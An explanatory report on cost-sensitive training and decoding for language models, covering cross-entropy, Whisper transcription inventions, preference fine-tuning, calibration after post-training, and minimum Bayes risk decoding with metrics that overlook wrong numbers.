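# Can task-weighted losses teach language models which errors matter?

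## Why does standard training treat a reversed meaning and a trivial slip alike?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the network produces a score for every entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

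Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, until the probabilities it assigns to words fit a large body of existing text. The usual method ignores how a wrong word would affect a reader. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation have long had methods that take this effect into account, and the question is whether such methods could help language models avoid harmful falsehoods.

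### The loss at one position

The text that a model learns to reproduce is the reference. At each position, training compares the model's probabilities with the token that the reference has there, using the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_t = -\sum_{w \in V} y_t[w]\,\ln \hat{y}_t[w]$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $\hat{y}_t[w]$ is the probability that the model gives to token $w$, and $y_t[w]$ is 1 for the token that comes next in the reference and 0 for every other token. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the zeros remove every term but one, so the loss at each position is $-\ln \hat{y}_t[w]$, where $w$ is the reference token. The loss for a passage is the average over its positions, and gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps to lower it. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the reference, so this is called likelihood training. Throughout training, the model receives the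 reference's earlier words as context, even where it would have produced different ones.

If a model gives "stop" a probability of 0.3 in the sentence "The patient should stop taking the tablets", the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$. The loss is the same whether the other 0.7 is all on "quit", which preserves the meaning, or all on "keep", which reverses the advice. The loss can even be lower for the more harmful model. A model with 0.25 on "stop" and 0.75 on "quit" has a loss of 1.39, while a model with 0.3 on "stop" and 0.7 on "keep" has a loss of 1.20, even though sampling from it would reverse the advice about seven times in ten.

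The corrections made in training have the same property. *EMO* (Ren, Wu and Zhu, 2023) derives how the loss changes with each token's score. For the reference token, the derivative is its probability minus one, so training raises its score. For any other token, the derivative is that token's probability, so training lowers its score in proportion to how probable it was. A wrong token with probability 0.7 gets the same downward push whether it is "quit" or "keep". In *EMO*'s words, all tokens other than the reference count as "equally incorrect". *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) reaches a similar result by rewriting the loss as a reward. The reference token gets a positive reward and every other token gets exactly zero. The other tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one.

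Ren and colleagues propose penalizing each wrong token by its distance from the reference token, measured using a trained model's vector representations of tokens. "Glad" should then be close to "happy", and "cat" far from "galaxy". This grades errors, but by how well two words fit each other's contexts. "Stop" and "keep" fit many of the same sentences, so the measure may well put them close together.

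### What a whole corpus adds

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known version of this complaint in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They wrote that maximum likelihood "has no distinction between important errors", such as made-up facts, and unimportant ones, such as the choice among synonyms.

Standard training does treat the two errors alike on a single example, but a model learns from many. Averaged over a corpus, the loss is the cross-entropy between the data's distribution and the model's, and it is lowest when the two match. Suppose that in contexts like the one above, writers use "stop" 60 times in 100, "quit" 38 times and "keep" twice. A model that reproduces those shares has an average loss of 0.75, while one that swaps the shares of "quit" and "keep" averages 1.81. Likelihood training therefore teaches a model to strongly prefer the synonym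 to the reversal, without any label to mark which is which.

Standard training separates errors by how often they appear in text, which is only a loose guide to how much harm they do. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. It is useful for a model to have information about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers, as it would if it imitated the population faithfully. Frequency is also a poor guide on rare subjects. The dose of an uncommon drug may appear in only a handful of documents, which may be too few to teach a model that one figure is right and ten times that figure is dangerous. The loss also treats the remaining errors alike. If the correct word is "stop", giving 2% probability to "keep" adds as much to the loss as giving 2% to a harmless misspelling.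 That may be tolerable if the probabilities are accurate and a program can account for the harm of each error later, when it chooses what to output.

### Unequal harm in speech recognition

Transcription shows the problem clearly, since there is a definite right answer, the words that somebody spoke. The standard score is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{substitutions} + \text{deletions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

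*Automatic Speech Recognition*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, works through a 13-word utterance from a telephone call in which the recognizer made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a word error rate of 76.9%. Word error rate is used to evaluate finished systems and is not itself a training loss, but it also weights every error equally, so losing "a" counts as much as losing "Tuesday". According to the chapter, researchers generally agree that content words should count for more, but have found it hard to agree on a metric that works in every application.

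*Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) lists six graded error rates, the oldest from 2015, including one that weights entities and sentiment words and one that uses clinicians' labels of each error's impact. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) shows why people keep proposing such measures by comparing two transcripts. The one with several wrong filler words keeps its meaning but has a higher word error rate than the one in which a single substitution corrupts a key entity and destroys the meaning.

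The best-documented harm comes from Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short audio segments through it in April and May 2023. The segments came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They compared two runs on the same audio, flagged passages that differed between the runs and were longer than the true transcript, and checked them by hand. In 187 segments (1.4%), Whisper had added phrases or sentences that nobody spoke. One speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed that correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

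Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained inventions, and Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of them harmful. Violent, sexual or stereotyping content appeared in 19%, false associations such as made-up names or illnesses in 13%, and false authority in 8%. The last group includes the line "Thank you for watching!", which many readers would call a nuisance, so the 38% depends on how harm is defined. An invented illness in a medical record is a clearer case of a consequential falsehood, a false statement that could lead a reader to a harmful belief or action. Inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group, and longer stretches without speech made them more likely.

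These inventions barely affect the word error rate. The segments averaged about 14 words, so if each of the 187 inventions ran to ten words, together they would add about one percentage point to the rate for the whole collection, the same as dropping one "the" in every hundred words. Koenecke and colleagues contrast an invented quotation with a slip like "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins". The two errors can lead to comparable rates, but a reader immediately recognizes the intended words behind the slip, while the invented quotation can permanently change the reader's impression of the speaker.

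The Whisper figures are from 2023, and the count is probably low because the method misses any invention that came out the same in both runs. But when the researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the system, only 12 still produced inventions. They also found none in the output of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI on the same segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison favors the other systems, because Whisper had already failed on all of these segments.

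Later work has not supported the conclusion. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, tested several recognizers on noise clips that should yield no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, which are not OpenAI products, each produced text for 25.2% of the clips. Whisper still has the fault too. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for the large-v3 version on non-speech audio, from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański and colleagues, 2025). Audio without speech is a much harsher test than interviews, so none of these rates is comparable with the 1.4%.

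*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that further training cut the rate of invented text on silence from 61.9% to 2.4%, but the model version best at producing no text on silence also deleted 58% of repeated speech. Whether a missing sentence is worse than an invented one depends on what the transcript is for.

### Training on comparisons

After the first round of likelihood training, developers usually move on to supervised fine-tuning, which continues with the same cross-entropy loss on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. The training text is better, but the loss still does not weight errors by how serious they are.

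Preference fine-tuning uses a different kind of data: judgements of which of two outputs is better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers then sample outputs from the language model and use reinforcement learning to raise

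$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term measures how far the model $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without this term, the model could drift towards outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, where reward scores are unreliable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without a separate reward model. The best solution to the objective above ties the reward of an output to the ratio between its new and old probabilities, which lets the loss for a pair depend on the language model alone:

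$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss includes an explicit wrong answer, but it has no term for how wrong that answer is.

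In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained reward models on them, and used the reward models' scores to fine-tune summarizers. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning. Part of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the gap.

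In one test of reversed meanings, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, so that whoever did something now had it done to them. The larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. Likelihood was a much poorer guide to quality in general. On pairs of summaries from the feedback-trained models, a supervised model's probabilities agreed with human preferences no better than chance, while the reward models agreed with them 62% of the time.

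This is good evidence that models learn something from comparisons that they had not learned from likelihood training on references, but it is weaker evidence about made-up facts. Labelers scored accuracy separately, and the feedback-trained models improved on it, but the clearest gain was in coverage, which is how much important material a summary includes. The researchers also had no baseline in which people spent the same effort writing better reference summaries, because they considered it too expensive.

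A comparison label also combines accuracy with everything else a person likes or dislikes about a text. In one pair, labelers compared two summaries of a post by a woman who was afraid of crying while she shopped for a wedding dress. One summary said that she had doubts about trying dresses on, which she had not said. The other was entirely accurate but left out most of the post. Four of seven labelers chose the inaccurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair by hand to show the tension between accuracy and coverage, so it isn't evidence of how often labelers choose that way.

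## If a model's probabilities are right, does its training need to know the costs?

A standard objection to weighting the loss is that it mixes two separate jobs. Training should teach a model how probable each word is. When the model writes, a program can weigh those probabilities against the harm each mistake would do. If the probabilities are right, this second step already makes the best choices available, so weighting the training loss by harm adds nothing.

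### The cheapest choice is not always the likeliest

The argument comes from research on classifiers, which are programs that assign examples to categories. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a cost matrix, a table whose entry $C(i,j)$ is the cost of choosing category $i$ when the right one is $j$. For an example $x$, the expected cost of choosing $i$ is

$$R(i \mid x) = \sum_j P(j \mid x)\, C(i,j)$$

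and the Bayes decision rule is to choose the category for which this is lowest. That can mean acting on the less likely possibility. A bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount.

Suppose a translation program has to decide whether a sentence needs the word "not". Leaving out a needed "not" has a penalty of 25, adding a needless one has a penalty of 2, and a correct choice has none. If $p$ is the probability that the sentence needs "not", the expected penalty is $2(1-p)$ for writing it and $25p$ for leaving it out. Writing it therefore has the lower expected penalty whenever $p$ exceeds 2/27, or about 7.4%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties, so we only need to agree that leaving out a needed "not" is 12.5 times as bad as adding a needless one.

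At a probability of 10%, writing "not" costs 1.8 on average and leaving it out costs 2.5. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, leaves it out. Sampling from the model's probabilities writes it one time in ten, for an average cost of 2.43. The cost rule always writes it here, which lowers the average cost by about a quarter compared with sampling, without any change to the model. For a user with the opposite priorities, the threshold moves to 92.6%, again with the same model. A loss with one set of costs built in would suit only one of these users.

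### What likelihood training aims at

The objection depends on training that produces the right probabilities. Cross-entropy, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones, is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. If a sentence needs "not" with probability $q$ and the model says $p$, the expected loss is

$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The derivative of the expected loss, $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = q$. When $q$ is 10%, the expected loss is 0.325 if the model predicts 10%, 0.409 if it predicts 2% and 0.693 if it predicts 50%.

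No real model finds the true probability in every case, but the cost rule can also work with calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, across all the cases where it assigns a 10% probability, the event happens 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. According to a theorem in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), someone who applies the cost rule as if calibrated predictions were the true probabilities does at least as well as with any other rule based on those predictions. This holds for every set of costs, and only calibrated predictions have this property.

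The theorem guarantees the best use of the predictions, however poor they are. For example, if 3% of sentences need "not", a model that predicts 3% for every sentence is perfectly calibrated, but the program never writes "not" because 3% is below the threshold.

Likelihood training estimates how often writers use a word in a given context, but the cost rule needs the probability that the word is right. The two are close in transcription and translation, because the reference is usually a correct answer, but they can be far apart in open text. For the misconception that half of all people hold, the cost rule would start from a probability of one half, even though the question is settled.

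### Changing the data or the labels

The objection puts costs in the decision threshold and leaves training alone. Two classical methods put them into training.

Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*, changed the data. They weighted each training example by the cost of getting it wrong or, for learning programs that cannot use weights, kept each example with a probability proportional to that cost. In the translation case, sentences that need "not" would get a weight of 25 and the rest a weight of 2. The weighted loss is then lowest at

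$$p' = \frac{25q}{25q + 2(1-q)}$$

A true probability of 10% becomes 58%. The new value passes 50% exactly when the true one passes 7.4%, so greedy decoding makes the cost-sensitive choice. But such sentences still need "not" only 10% of the time. A user who knows the weights can recover that figure by dividing the odds by 12.5. Elkan proved a matching result for resampling, which here means keeping all of the sentences with "not" and 8% of those without it.

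MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos published in 1999, changes the labels. It trains many copies of a classifier on random resamples of the data and averages their probabilities, a technique called bagging. It then relabels every training example with the category that has the lowest expected cost and trains one new classifier on the result. A sentence with a 10% chance of needing "not" would be labeled "not", whatever its original label. According to *Metacost*, a documentation page for University of Waikato software, the results should be similar to those of bagging followed by the cost rule. The single classifier runs faster and may be easier to interpret.

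With perfect learning, all these approaches produce the same decisions. Elkan preferred adjusting the threshold, and argued that rebalancing the data has little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time. But the paper notes that the threshold can fail when all categories but one are rare, because the decision-tree program C4.5 then often prunes its tree to a single node that assigns everything to the common category. That tree gives every case the same probabilities, so no threshold can separate risky cases from safe ones.

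### When the model cannot learn everything

A model with too little capacity can lose the same information without any pruning. Suppose it has room to learn only one of two distinctions. The first is between contexts where a harmless filler word has a probability of 50% and those where its probability is 90%. The second is between contexts where "not" has a probability of 1% and those where its probability is 14%. If all four kinds of context are equally common, likelihood training favors the first distinction, because learning it lowers the average loss at the relevant position by 0.10, compared with only 0.04 for the second.

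The model then outputs 7.5% for every sentence that might need "not". This probability is calibrated, and the program writes "not" every time, at an average cost of 1.85. If the model had learned the other distinction, the average cost would have been 0.99. Here a loss that included the costs would have taught the model that distinction, which no later step can supply.

Theorists have studied this trade-off in problems such as how much stock a shop should order. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) compares two approaches. One fits a model by likelihood and then uses it to optimize the decision, while the other trains the model directly on the cost of the decisions. Fitting first is better if the family of models contains the truth and there is enough data. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven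 Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to models that are wrong to varying degrees. When the model is wrong enough, training on the cost is better, and more data does not remove that advantage. When the model is only slightly wrong, fitting first can still produce fewer very costly decisions.

These results assume smooth cost functions and simple statistical models, so they don't show which case applies to a language model. A large language model could easily learn both distinctions in the example above. Limited capacity is more likely to be a problem for small models that have to run on a phone.

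### Calibration before and after post-training

Likelihood training tends to produce calibrated language models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model were 70% confident on questions that it answers correctly 60% of the time, lowering its confidence on them would reduce its loss. Training should already have made any improvement that easy.

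They ran more than 650 experiments on models from several families. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Grouping by meaning suits this report's question because how much an error matters depends on what the answer means, not its exact words. Base models, which have had only the first round of likelihood training, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Even those with under a billion parameters did well. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

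Post-training, the supervised and preference fine-tuning that follows pretraining, often made models overconfident. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the change in six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. This average is called the expected calibration error, and a perfect score is zero.

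| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

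Every model became more accurate and less calibrated. The average calibration error rose by 15.8 percentage points, 13.1 from post-training itself and the rest from the chat format. For yes-or-no predictions, Gopalan and Hu give bounds on how much someone who trusts the model can lose from such an error. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the loss in the worst-case decision is between the square of the calibration error and twice the error. For an error of 0.24, the worst-case loss is between 0.06 and 0.48.

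Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not separate supervised from preference fine-tuning, but Nakkiran and colleagues compare them using three versions of Mistral 7B. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. Theory would predict this, since supervised fine-tuning uses a proper scoring rule and DPO does not, but the comparison covers only one family of models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to the leading systems of late 2026.

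Temperature scaling can partly reverse the damage. It divides all of a model's scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labeled examples. It works less well on unfamiliar text when those examples come from a different domain. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of trained text classifiers on a new domain to 0.059 when the temperature was fitted on labeled examples from that domain, but only to between 0.10 and 0.12 when it was fitted on the old domain.

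Some developers now build products that follow the objection's approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes "decision models" that return a probability for each option instead of text and are trained with an objective that includes proper scoring rules. The user then applies the costs to those probabilities. Calibration is still uneven. On the social-science tasks in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), the models' calibration error remained between 0.031 and 0.105 even after temperature scaling.

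### A good average can hide a bad decision

Calibration error is an average, and events with serious consequences are often rare. Suppose a model gives "not" a 3% probability in a group of medical sentences that need it 10% of the time. The program will leave the word out, which is the wrong choice. If those sentences make up 1% of the test, they add only 0.0007 to the calibration error.

The usual measure, confidence calibration, is also too narrow. Nakkiran and colleagues used this measure, which concerns only the probability of the model's top answer. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proved that confidence calibration is equivalent to a guarantee for one family of decisions about whether to give the top answer or say "I don't know" for a fixed penalty, so it offers no guarantee for a program that has to act on a 7% chance.

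Calibrating the full set of probabilities would cover every decision, but the data it requires can grow exponentially with the number of categories. Zhao and colleagues propose decision calibration as a compromise. For every cost matrix with a limited number of actions, the average cost predicted from the model's probabilities must equal the actual average cost. They tested the idea on a classifier that recognized seven skin conditions with about 90% accuracy. If a hospital had used it to decide whom to treat, the actual cost would generally have been much higher than predicted. After recalibration, the two figures nearly matched. In a broader test with 500 random cost matrices, recalibration lowered the actual cost only slightly, so its main benefit was a realistic estimate of that cost.

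*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that decision calibration needs only a modest amount of data but is computationally inefficient. Free text makes this worse because every possible sentence is both a category and an action. Decision calibration suits a language model best when there are only a few options, such as stating a dose or referring the reader to a pharmacist.

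### When nobody applies the costs

The objection also assumes that some program applies the cost rule. An ordinary chatbot samples its words or picks the most probable ones, and neither method uses the costs. One could instead state the costs in the prompt and leave the decision to the model.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families act on their own probabilities. In one case, the model read about a student and chose whether to offer academic support. Needless support cost 100 and a missed dropout cost 1,000, so the right choice was to offer support whenever the probability of dropout was above 9.1%. When the models had to answer immediately, each contradicted the probability it had just stated in between a quarter and a half of its decisions. The stated probabilities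 also changed when the prompt mentioned payoffs, although the evidence was the same. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for the three best models. The researchers add that earlier evaluations found frontier models fairly coherent, so the problem may be mostly limited to small models.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on worked examples. Each target contained the model's own earlier probability, the cost calculation and the lowest-cost action. Contradictions fell below 2% for those three models when the problem used a familiar type of description, but were more common with new types. The training loss was ordinary unweighted cross-entropy. As in MetaCost, the costs entered through the targets, so a model can learn to take costs into account without any change to the loss.

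When there are only two possible actions, a single probability threshold is enough to choose between them. A translation program that chooses a whole sentence has no such threshold and has to compare each candidate with all the other sentences that might be right.

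## How do speech and translation systems pick the output with the lowest expected cost?

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes this comparison. It is Elkan's cost rule with sentences in place of categories. For an input $x$, such as a recording or a sentence in another language, the program outputs

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{h} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, C(h, y)$$

Here $h$ is a candidate output, $y$ runs over the sentences that might be right, $P(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for $y$, and $C(h,y)$ is the cost of outputting $h$ when $y$ is right. The sum is the expected cost, or risk, of $h$.

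*Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Eikema and Aziz, 2021) traces minimum Bayes risk decoding to research on parsing and speech recognition in the 1990s. Later papers usually credit Goel and Byrne, who applied it to speech recognition in 2000, and Kumar and Byrne, who brought it to machine translation in 2004.

### Three versions of a warning

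Suppose a model is translating a medicine label and assigns all its probability to three sentences, A, B and C. A and B mean the same thing but differ slightly in style, so outputting one when the other is right has a cost of 1. Confusing either with C has a cost of 25.

| Candidate | Probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Do not take with alcohol" | 0.40 | 11.40 |
| B: "Don't take with alcohol" | 0.15 | 11.65 |
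| C: "Take with alcohol" | 0.45 | 13.75 |

The expected cost is $0.15 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 25 = 11.40$ for A and $0.55 \times 25 = 13.75$ for C. MBR decoding outputs A, although C is the most probable sentence.

MBR decoding chooses A because A and B together have 55% of the probability, and mistaking one for the other has only a small cost. The exact size of the larger cost hardly matters here, since any value above 1.5 gives the same choice. If every mismatch has the same cost, however, the expected cost of a sentence is proportional to one minus its probability, so MBR decoding chooses C, the most probable sentence. Choosing the most probable sentence is therefore a special case of MBR decoding in which a paraphrase and a reversed meaning have the same cost.

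The example assigns a cost of 25 both to dropping a needed warning and to adding a needless one. With these costs, the system would pick C once its probability reached about 50%. But a needless warning does much less harm. If its cost is 2, the expected costs of A and B fall to 1.05 and 1.30, while C stays at 13.75. The system then picks A until the probability of C passes about 92.5%. For a dangerous error, making the cost depend on the direction of the mistake can matter more than making the cost large.

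### Estimating the cost from samples

A model spreads its probability over far too many sentences to list. Early systems used the list of sentences produced by beam search, which builds sentences one token at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial sentences. Eikema and Aziz showed that such a list gives a biased estimate of the expected score, and they recommend sampling sentences from the model's probabilities instead.

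In the simplest version, the program first samples $N$ sentences, which serve as the candidates. It then treats each sample as if it were the reference and scores every candidate against it. The score comes from a utility function $u$, which works like a cost function except that higher is better. Finally, the program averages each candidate's scores and outputs the candidate with the highest average:

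$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} u(y^{(n)}, h)$$

Here $H$ is the set of candidates and $y^{(n)}$ is the $n$th sample. The formula contains no probabilities because likely sentences appear more often among the samples.

The average is only an estimate. With the original costs in the label example, if a program draws 20 samples, at least half of them would be C in about 41% of runs, and the program would then nearly always output "Take with alcohol". This would happen in about 18% of runs with 100 samples and about 0.1% with 1,000. If a needless warning costs only 2, even 20 samples are almost always enough.

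Eikema and Aziz tested the method on translation between English and German, Romanian and Nepali. Quality improved steadily on two automatic metrics as they increased the number of samples from 30 to 405. With beam search, quality often falls as the search keeps more partial sentences, because it gets closer to the most probable translation, which can be much too short or even empty. A translation model typically spreads its probability over many similar, acceptable sentences, so a bad one can be the most probable even if its own probability is low.

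### Choosing a utility function

The utility function determines which errors count. Older translation metrics measure overlap with the reference. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and chrF counts shared character sequences. Replacing a word with its antonym lowers the BLEU score exactly as much as replacing it with a synonym, a known weakness that Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) mention in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*.

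MBR decoding cannot make up for a poor utility function. Suppose the cost in the label example is the number of words an editor would have to insert, delete or change. A differs from both B and C by two words, and B and C differ by one. The expected costs are then 1.20 for A, 1.25 for B and 0.95 for C, so the program picks C and tells the patient to take the medicine with alcohol.

Neural metrics are designed to assess meaning. BLEURT is a neural network trained on human quality ratings to score a translation against a reference. COMET is similar but also uses the source sentence. Such metrics can give a high score to a good translation that shares few words with the reference. Amrhein and Sennrich report that people prefer translations chosen with BLEURT to those from beam search if the translation model is strong enough. The model must be strong because its samples are used in place of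 correct translations.

### Wrong numbers that the metric overlooks

Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding to look for errors that COMET fails to penalize. If a metric doesn't penalize some kind of error, a program that searches for high-scoring translations will tend to output ones with that error. They trained their own models to translate between German and English, drew 100 samples per sentence and compared the translations that different metrics selected.

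In one source text, a musician called Green left a band in 1970. MBR decoding with chrF++, a variant of chrF, kept the date, but with COMET it chose a translation with 1980 instead. Most of the samples in such cases had the right number. Amrhein and Sennrich counted number errors across the test set, checking by hand to exclude harmless differences such as "3 pm" versus "15:00".

| Utility function | Share of numbers with a genuine error |
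|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET trained on overall quality ratings | 7.2% |
| COMET trained on severity-based scores | 16.6% |

The last model, which was trained on scores based on translators' annotations of individual errors and their severity, let through more than twice as many wrong numbers as the other COMET model. Numbers in the beam search output matched the source more often than those in any MBR system's output, although the researchers did not check the beam search errors by hand.

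They also measured the weakness directly in the COMET model trained on overall ratings, by changing one detail in a correct translation and recording how far the score fell on average. For German to English, replacing one digit in a number lowered the score by 0.024, while replacing one letter in a noun lowered it by 0.270, about eleven times as much. For English to German, the drops were 0.011 and 0.180. Many readers would still recognize the misspelled noun, but they could not detect a wrong digit without the source. Adding a digit, which could turn a dose of 5 milligrams into 50, lowered the score by 0.047 in one direction and 0.024 in the other.

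The imperfect samples used as references were not the main reason COMET penalized number errors too little. When Amrhein and Sennrich used human translations as references instead, COMET became more sensitive to every kind of change, but noun errors still lowered its score about five times as much as number errors on average. Its penalty for wrong names was also too small. The researchers noticed that some of the chosen translations reversed the meaning, but they did not count these.

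Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 deliberately damaged translations, with lowered scores, to its 640,000 training examples. The largest of the three penalties they tried made COMET more sensitive to several kinds of number and name error than to noun errors, but the metric still lowered scores too little when a digit was replaced. With the retrained metric, MBR decoding's score for agreement with the numbers in the source rose from 90.3 to 92.7 out of 100 for German to English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English to German. Beam search scored about 96 in both directions. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, which would be hard to undo with a little extra training.

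### Combining metrics

The metrics in that study date from 2020 and 2021. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested newer ones, including MetricX and XCOMET, on translations by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They sampled 128 translations of each source text. Human raters then marked the errors in the chosen translations of 400 source texts for each of six language pairs.

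MBR decoding with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In some cases the raters found its translations significantly worse, even though they scored significantly better on other neural metrics. A better score on a different metric is therefore not enough to show that the translations have improved.

In one example, a customer asks whether an order has been sent. In the Chinese source, the seller replies "not yet" and could ship it in the afternoon. Selecting by either MetricX or XCOMET gave a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet. It reads well, but the rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy and gave the greedy translation none.

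Human evaluators had previously rated MBR decoding above greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from better fluency and style, which modern language models already have. In their tests, using a single metric reduced accuracy for most language pairs. They also point out that MetricX compares candidates with one another without using the source, so an invented detail that appears in many samples can raise a candidate's score.

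To address this, they ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and chose the candidate with the best average rank. The most successful combination used all the neural and overlap-based metrics whose licenses allow commercial use. Human raters found its translations significantly better than greedy ones overall, and it was the best system for every language pair except English to Hindi. On Chinese product manuals, the average penalty for accuracy errors was 1.38 with greedy decoding, 2.19 with MetricX alone and 0.96 with the combination.

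Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, use a result about averages to explain why combining scores helps. The squared error of an average score equals the average squared error of the individual scores minus their variance. Suppose people would give a translation 0.4 and three metrics give it 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7. The individual squared errors average 0.057, but the metrics' mean of 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.01. If all three metrics fail to penalize a wrong digit and give 0.9, their variance is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

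A combination should therefore include at least one metric that is sensitive to the type of error being targeted. Amrhein and Sennrich found that BLEU and chrF are more sensitive to changes in numbers and names than to changes in ordinary nouns, so including these overlap metrics may give some protection against wrong numbers. Kovacs and colleagues did not count number errors separately, so their study does not show whether the newer metrics are still weak at detecting them or whether the combination fixed this. They also tested only one translation model and used a single rater for each translation.

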